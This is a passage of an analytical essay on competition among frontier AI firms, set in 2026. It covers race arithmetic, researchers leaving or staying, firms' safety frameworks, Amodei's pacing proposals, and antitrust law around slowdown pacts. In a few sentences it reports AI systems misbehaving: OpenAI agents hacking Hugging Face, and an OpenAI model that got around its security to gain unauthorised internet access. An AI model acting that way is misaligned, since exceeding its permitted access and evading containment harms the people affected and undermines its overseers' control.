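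*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes a similar objection, that Anthropic's example leads other firms to compete on safety but also to race towards superintelligence. Amodei accepts that a company can encourage better practices from second place, though less effectively. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. When Anthropic held Claude back in 2022, it could say that it was hardly pushing anyone. Its effect on other firms' speed is now much larger, and it has to show that its influence on their safety outweighs that effect.

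The argument also seldom justifies skipping precautions, because a firm's only reason to take part is that it is safer than its rival, and each test it cuts to stay ahead makes it less safe. A firm in the first example could shorten its tests to improve its chances, raising its own risk from 5 to 6 percent. To keep the total at 7.5 percent, it would have to win 62.5 percent of the time instead of 50. If its risk rose to 8 percent, even certain victory would leave the total above 7.5 percent.

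The arithmetic alone includes no upper limit on acceptable danger. If the rival had an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster and the firm 40 percent, the firm could still claim that it was helping because its entry lowered the overall risk to 60 percent. Few people would want to take part in such a race. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and *Core views on AI safety* likewise describes a plan to work towards preventing the development of dangerous AI if safety proved unachievable. Both commitments depend on more than whether a worse firm would otherwise win.

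### Whether someone else would build it anyway

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei calls humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". Karpf replies that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. They may be talking about different things. Powerful AI could be certain to arrive eventually but not this decade, and a firm that brings it forward by five years makes an important difference. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

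The argument is sensitive to this premise. Suppose the rival in the first example had only a 60 percent chance of going ahead alone, perhaps because its investors would have lost interest, but will certainly go ahead once it has a competitor. The risk is then 6 percent without the firm and 7.5 percent with it, even if neither firm hurries. Under these assumptions, entry can help only if the rival was at least 75 percent likely to go ahead anyway.

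Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing can create the opponent it is meant to beat, because a country that races gives its rivals cause to fear domination, and they may conclude that a joint slowdown is impossible. The paper is mainly about whether racing serves a country's own interests, but they hold that the same reasons count against racing morally. They also doubted that a race to AGI had begun at the time of writing, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved freely between leading laboratories, and many firms let anyone download their models.

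In this version of the game, each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Racing alone is no better than mutual restraint because a lead in AI may not bring lasting dominance. Rivals could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres.

With these payoffs, a country that cannot influence its rival still has reason to race, because racing is as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. The case for restraint therefore depends on the country's influence over its rival. If racing would make the rival certain to race too, the country gets 1 by racing and an average of 3(1 − q) by holding back, where q is the chance that the rival races anyway. Holding back is then better when q is below two-thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs matters, so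 the exact threshold means little. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they think no rival is.

Firms were already competing hard by 2026, so a firm that held back would have been less likely to prevent a race. But firms can use the same argument to justify every further increase in speed. If OpenAI and Anthropic each speed up because of the other, both can truthfully say that their rival won't stop, even though their own speed is part of the reason.

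Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also challenge the case for doing safety research at the frontier. They accept that researchers may need advanced models to study, but if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation. Tests that reveal a danger are also of little use to a firm that feels unable to stop. Some protections, such as new laws and agreements between governments, take time however good the models become.

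### Every firm thinks it is the safer one

Two firms may each believe that their own risk is 5 percent and the other's is 10. They cannot both be right. Suppose that each actually has a risk of 10 percent, and that competition multiplies both risks by 1.2. A firm that joins with an even chance of winning expects to lower the total risk from 10 percent to 9, but actually raises it to 12. People who think highly of their own caution are also more likely to start an AI company to keep a worse one from winning than equally careful people who doubt themselves, so the firms that enter will tend to overestimate their own safety.

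A firm can allow for this. If it thinks it is equally likely to be half as dangerous as its rival or just as dangerous, it should treat its risk as three-quarters of the rival's. For a firm that wins half the time, this lowers the break-even multiplier from 1.33 to about 1.14.

Money makes the error more likely. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's 2023 statement, Matuschak finds the statement unpersuasive partly because it does not discuss the incentives of founders, funders and employees, who all stand to gain from going faster. He also finds no explanation of why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Amodei's story about recruits is an answer to the second complaint, but it is the company's own account of its influence.

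People who have worked at Anthropic disagree about how much safer it is than its rivals. Jacob Coxon, who researched model training at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Revkin (2026), in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, reproduces his statement that "neither company is acting responsibly". Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had recently hacked another company, Hugging Face. Benton attributes the absence of an equally severe incident at Anthropic partly to luck.

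Some who stayed at Anthropic share the worry of those who chose to leave. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that key staff still at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads its research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him as saying that Anthropic "is trying its best" but has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence. If no company knows how to solve the problem, one that tries harder than its rivals could still be about as dangerous as they are.

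### Leaving or staying

In October 2026, Bengio put this question to the firms' employees in an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. In it, he rejects each American company's claim that it must win the race because only it will use AI morally. He thinks no company is ready to build the systems at stake safely, and that safety work inside the firms is not slowing the race enough. He also describes how he once avoided the same question, believing what he needed to believe to continue research he loved. Bengio was also recruiting, since he runs LawZero, a non-profit trying to design safer AI. But he grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all the information and resources that insiders have.

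Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written about AI risk for years, had answered much the same challenge eleven months earlier, when he was about to join Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he says he thinks the world would be worse without Anthropic. Frontier companies can do some useful things better than others can, such as setting an example in testing for danger, sharing credible evidence of it and supporting regulation. He expects these benefits to outweigh Anthropic's part in speeding up the race, but is less sure than he would like to be.

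Carlsmith adds that he might be right to work there even if the company did more harm than good, as long as his own work did good. This is George's problem, except that George would be making weapons a little more slowly than his replacement, whereas a safety researcher may be making a dangerous product safer. If she leaves, the company will probably hire someone less able or less worried, and the product will be more dangerous. Her reason to stay is weaker if her work mainly helps the company release models sooner.

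Bengio was writing to all of these researchers at once, and the effect of all of them leaving may differ from the effect of one leaving. A company can replace one safety researcher out of a hundred but would struggle to replace them all. If the whole team left and the company carried on at the same speed, its risk might rise from 5 to 8 percent, and the total in the first example from 7.5 to 9. But if the race had been multiplying both risks by 1.3, the total was already 9.75 percent, and a mass departure that ended the race would lower it to 9, even with less careful staff. Researchers who each consider only their own replacement may therefore stay, even though they could do more good by all leaving together.

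Carlsmith takes other drawbacks of staying at Anthropic seriously. A salary and shares can distort a person's judgement, colleagues can come to think alike, and outsiders may read a cautious person's presence as an endorsement. He also worries that the company already employs too large a share of the people who work on AI safety. He planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave, and the company agreed that he could write about AI in general without its approval.

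Benton chose to keep working on the same problem from outside, at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. Anthropic has since begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to that of its employees. When outsiders can see more, a worried researcher gives up less by leaving, and it is harder for a company to go on believing that it is the safe one without anyone checking.

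## Promises and agreements to slow down together

A firm can make its restraint more believable by putting it in writing before the temptation to race arises. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage before AGI could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI planned to work out the details case by case, but gave as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

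### What firms have written about their rivals

OpenAI's promise weakens the motive to race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take full precautions when enmity is zero, because none of them minds losing to a careful rival. A firm that expected to join the winner would be close to that position, and the leader could take its time over tests without worrying that the firm would overtake it. But OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival was careful enough, and firms tend to overestimate how safe they are compared with others. Two firms a few months apart could each think the other should step aside. The promise also did not apply when the leader was careless, which is when outsiders are in most danger.

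OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still included the clause in 2023, as a way of helping other organisations with safety instead of racing them. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new principles no longer included it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. On that view, helping a single project to win is no longer clearly good. But OpenAI also gave up the promise just as AGI seemed to be getting closer, when keeping it was most likely to require a sacrifice.

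Most of what firms have written on this subject since 2018 concerns when they may relax their own precautions because a rival has done so. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards for models with certain dangerous abilities, but OpenAI may adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Google DeepMind takes a similar position in the 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It argues that some precautions do much less for society unless every relevant developer takes them, so its own adoption of them may depend on what the others do.

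Anthropic has changed its position the most. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), it promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, except perhaps in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. The second version (2024) let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If it did so, it would have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the American government to act.

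In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to stop development regardless of what its rivals did. It separated what it would do alone from what it recommended to the whole industry, and argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It would still delay a dangerous model, but only while it had a significant lead.

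When one firm is already careless, another that becomes careless adds little risk only in some cases. In the earlier example of a criminal who tries one model after another, a firm that drops its own tests raises his chance of getting help by about four percentage points if four rivals are careless, but by 18 if only one is. One careless developer is enough to trigger the clauses that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote, though OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent the change in that case if OpenAI applies it strictly. A rival's carelessness also doesn't reduce the danger that a firm's own model will escape its control.

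A threat to match a careless rival might still discourage carelessness. Shops that promise to match any lower price can keep prices high, because a competitor that cuts its price wins no customers. In the two-firm race with x = 20, a firm that knew its rival would match it at once would get 30 from racing fast and 50 from being careful, so it would stay careful. But these clauses take effect only after a rival has released its model, when it may already have gained its lead. If the threat fails to deter the rival, carrying it out puts at risk members of the public who did nothing to provoke it.

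Anthropic's promise to delay while it leads is closer to the pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe. The leader gives up its lead but stays in the race. According to Amodei, though, American frontier firms are rarely more than a few months apart, so the promise would rarely allow more than a few months of extra care. Also, only Anthropic decides whether it has a significant lead.

### The letter, the call and the accord

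In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* that the signatories included senior executives of competing companies. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

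The letter did not commit anyone to slowing down. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help create common knowledge that coordination might be needed. This could be useful in an assurance game, where each firm must believe that the others would like to be careful and that they expect the same of it. The signatories were asking for ways to make such expectations reliable and did not yet have any to propose.

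On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which it promised to take unilaterally. The rest of the plan depended on others. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and considered admitting them essential for verifying any later agreement on pace.

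*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly expressed agreement the same day. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) adds Microsoft's Satya Nadella to the supporters and notes that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, had dissented two days earlier. Public support required little of these executives and was not a conditional commitment, which is a promise to hold back if specified rivals do the same. Such a promise would have to state which work would stop, for how long, and what the rivals had to do.

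At the end of September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits can reassure a rival if an independent auditor publishes the results, but oversight by a company's own board cannot, since its members answer for the company's success.

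OpenAI also slowed down that month, though not as part of any plan. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around its security and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The delay did not depend on what anyone else did. Because OpenAI was responding to a fault it had already found, the delay is little evidence of how long the company would wait for a danger it only suspected.

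### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model for at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. He said no safety incident had prompted the delay. It let Anthropic move people to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The delay will continue if Amodei is not satisfied with progress by January.

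Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves. Amodei calls these measures "voluntary and unilateral", and neither depends on what rivals do. But he describes the 14-day wait as an experiment, so Anthropic could end it without breaking a promise.

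Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay in such a close race. Writing for the AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan used, Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that it will put off the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is this small because Anthropic's research continues while pretraining is delayed. On these figures, Anthropic delays pretraining by two to three weeks for each day the public gains. Anthropic may also fall back by less than six weeks in the race, since its researchers can use what they learn during the delay.

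Lifland's median measures only lost time, and he thinks the model behind it slightly understates the effect. Stronger security could matter much more than three days of lost time if it stopped someone from stealing an AI model. The estimate shows that a firm can sacrifice a lot without slowing the technology much, so the length of a delay is a poor measure of what it achieves.

The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up. Lifland's model suggests that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The second delay is longer because the waits add up as each model helps to build the next. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. Lifland generously assumed that the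 wait would apply to every small improvement. Otherwise, a company might avoid the wait by improving its models gradually and arguing that no single step advanced the frontier.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop. Even if the most dangerous capabilities were six generations of Claude away, which he considers optimistic, the waits would total only twelve weeks. The Straits Times notes that Anthropic chose a shorter wait than Amodei recommends for everyone, and attributes the choice to pressure from investors and rivals. The two positions are consistent, because a longer wait is easier to bear if rivals must wait too. But the difference suggests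 that Anthropic, acting alone, will provide only part of the restraint that Amodei thinks necessary.

Rivals would also have to believe that the delay is real. After StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. METR, whose evaluators work inside Anthropic, could settle the matter better than either reader because it could see what the company's computers were doing and what its managers had planned.

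The 14-day wait is harder to check. An evaluator would have to know which models Anthropic's staff and AI agents were using, and for what. Some uses would be hard to classify. For example, a safety researcher might use the new model to write a better test, which a colleague might then use to train a more capable model. A rival deciding whether to copy the wait would need to know how METR treated such cases, but would not need to see the research itself, which Anthropic would be unlikely to want to share.

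### When a pact to slow down becomes a cartel

If rivals agreed to wait together, each would fall less far behind than if it waited alone. But the market failures approach normally condemns such agreements. Like a pact to keep prices high, an agreement to release new models later deprives buyers of a benefit of competition.

However, efficiency does not always favour competition. Suppose all the frontier firms agree to spend three more months testing their next models. Together they have 50 million subscribers, who would each have valued the new model at $2 a month more than the old one, so the delay costs subscribers $300 million. If the tests save the public an average of $1 billion by preventing accidents, the pact has a net benefit of $700 million, but if they save only $100 million, it has a net cost of $200 million. The firms may profit either way, because they can keep selling their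 old models without improving them, so their support for the pact is not evidence that it is worthwhile.

The terms of a pact are evidence of its purpose. A pact meant to protect safety would restrict firms only as much as safety requires. Firms might agree on which dangers to test for and how thoroughly, and leave each other free to set prices, choose customers and release a model as soon as it passes the tests. If they instead agreed not to release any model before April, a firm that found a faster way to run the same tests would gain nothing from it, and neither would its customers.

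If AI improves itself faster than people can understand it, tests cannot replace extra time, and only a limit on speed will help. A pact to slow down need not keep products from customers. Amodei's waiting period restricts the use of a new model to build its successor, but a firm could sell the model in the meantime. Subscribers would keep the products they already had, though they would lose some of the later benefit of faster progress.

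Publicity is a useful sign that an agreement is about safety, since sellers who fix prices usually have to hide it from buyers, whereas a safety pact becomes more credible when outsiders can read it. But publicity is not enough on its own. The rule struck down in the most important American case on safety and competition was printed in a professional code of ethics.

Outside oversight matters for two reasons. First, firms that write their own pact might well set a standard that protects them but leaves people outside the industry exposed, and Karpf asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Second, firms need to know whether their rivals are complying, but sharing launch dates and research plans with each other would give them the information they need to stop competing. An independent evaluator can collect this information from every firm and report only whether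 each has kept its word.

A pact should also leave prices alone and let new firms enter the market. A required audit that costs $20 million would take 0.2 percent of sales at a company that sells $10 billion a year and 40 percent at one that sells $50 million, so it could protect big firms from competition even if it found no safety problems. Requiring less of companies whose models are well behind the frontier would avoid most of this.

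Laws can have the same effect as private pacts. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture", accusing its supporters of using regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Parts of the plan could do this, because Anthropic could afford mandatory risk assessments and outside testing more easily than a small competitor could. The waiting period would mostly hold back the leaders, since it would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities. Amodei also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the new rules, according to passages quoted by Mowshowitz. A company that only wanted protection would be more likely to ask for immunity. The charge is a good reason to examine how each rule would affect small firms,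 but not to reject all the rules because a large firm proposed them.

### American law

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal and judge many others by their effect on competition. The ban applies only to agreements, so a firm that slows down alone does not break it. Whether a slowdown is "unilateral," to use Amodei's word, therefore matters legally as well as ethically. Slowing down alone carries the least legal risk, though it is also the least effective kind of restraint.

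In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a code of ethics that stopped engineers from competing on price by requiring clients to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to offer cheap, careless work and endanger the public. Some of those endangered would be people who had never hired an engineer but used the buildings and bridges that engineers designed.

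The Court rejected this defence. It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, including for the quality and safety of what people buy, so judges could not consider whether competition was bad for engineering. An exception for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". People who thought competition was dangerous in their industry had to take the argument to Congress.

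This is close to Heath's reasoning but more rigid. For Heath, the reason for protecting competition disappears where it harms third parties. The Court would not let competitors decide when that had happened. There is a good argument for its caution, since almost any cartel can claim to prevent some harm, and its members are poor judges of their own case. But as a result, an efficient pact could still be illegal.

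The decision leaves room for some cooperation on safety. The engineers had restricted bidding itself, whereas a technical standard can leave firms free to compete on price, quality and speed. In 2014, American antitrust authorities announced that companies could generally share information about cyberattacks without breaking the law, because such information is technical and unlikely to help them fix prices. AI firms that warned each other about a new way to misuse their models would have a similar defence. An agreement to improve their models more slowly would be much harder to defend, because quality is one of the main things AI firms compete on.

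Antitrust law also complicates conditional commitments. If one firm publicly offers to wait three months provided its rivals do the same, and the rivals announce that they will, the firms have come close to making an agreement. The Federal Trade Commission has taken action against companies for inviting a competitor to raise prices, even though the competitor refused. A firm that wants to make the sincere offer Hobbes would require takes less legal risk by offering to run specific tests than by offering to hold back a product.

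### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit technical development. Unlike the Sherman Act, it has a written exception for agreements that improve production or promote progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and do not eliminate it.

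The European Commission has treated similar agreements about pollution very differently. In a decision published in 2000, it approved an agreement among makers of washing machines to stop selling their least efficient models. This set a minimum standard that any of them could exceed. Some customers would have to pay more, but the Commission estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times as large as the extra cost. In 2021, by contrast, it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel.

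AI firms could agree on either a minimum or a maximum level of safety. If they all promised to test for certain dangers for at least a month, each could still test for longer. If they promised not to publish more alarming test results than their rivals, or not to offer stronger safeguards, they would be doing what the car makers did, even if they called it a safety pact.

Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, companies that claim a sustainability agreement benefits society must show how much of the benefit goes to consumers in the affected market, and that share must at least make up for what those consumers lose. If the Commission treated AI safety the same way, the pact in the earlier example would have to give subscribers protection worth at least the $300 million it cost them. It would pass if subscribers received 40 percent of the $1 billion benefit, or $400 million, but fail if they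 received 20 percent, or $200 million, even though society as a whole would still gain $700 million. Protection for patients who never use AI would not count, although they have the best claim to it.

Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield analysed such conflicts in a 2021 article on AI and antitrust, mainly under European law. They considered several proposals for cooperation, including a promise like OpenAI's to stop competing and help a rival. Keeping such a promise is legally risky because it would remove one of the few competitors near the frontier and pool its knowledge with another firm's. They argue that firms can avoid much of the difficulty by designing their cooperation with competition law in mind from the start. For OpenAI's clause, that might mean helping only with safety research, though a firm that did only this would still be racing.

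### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's September call, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint in the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is built from the companies' own public statements. The subscribers allege that Amodei's essay and the replies of Altman, Musk and Hassabis amounted to an agreement to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. They also want to represent other subscribers across the United States.

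To win under the Sherman Act, plaintiffs must show an agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behavior by competitors is not enough, because each may have its own reasons. The executives did more than behave alike, since they responded to a proposal on the same day. But agreeing that the industry should slow down is different from agreeing to slow down. The delays that followed also had separate explanations. OpenAI's came after a security failure, and Amodei attributed Anthropic's to a higher standard it had set for itself.

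The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. American law protects such requests even when competitors make them together and hope to profit. In 1961, the Supreme Court ruled in favour of railways that had campaigned jointly for laws that would hurt trucking firms. Companies can therefore ask the government to impose a delay that they might be forbidden to arrange among themselves.

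Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and, in the September essay, asked the government to mediate between the companies or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need an exemption or a new law to start work. Both could be right, since firms can already publish their tests or let in outside evaluators, but an agreement on pace might well need legal protection.

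Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose a way to organise safety talks without one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about an exemption in November 2026, most respondents opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would suit the simpler forms of cooperation. Companies can already describe a plan to the Department of Justice and ask whether the department would sue to stop it, which costs much less than litigation. But the department's answer does not bind private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers.

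A narrow antitrust exemption can include government supervision. Under the Defense Production Act, the American government can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and companies that follow them gain a defence against antitrust claims. Officials must supervise the meetings, and the Attorney General must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. An agreement on AI testing under similar terms would meet most of the criteria for a genuine safety pact, though lawyers would have to determine whether the Act could cover one.

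With a binding rule, competitors would not need to agree among themselves. The rule would also apply to companies that had refused to join a pact, which are the ones the others have most reason to fear. The American government showed how abruptly it could act in June 2026 when, as Parekh recounts, it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's.
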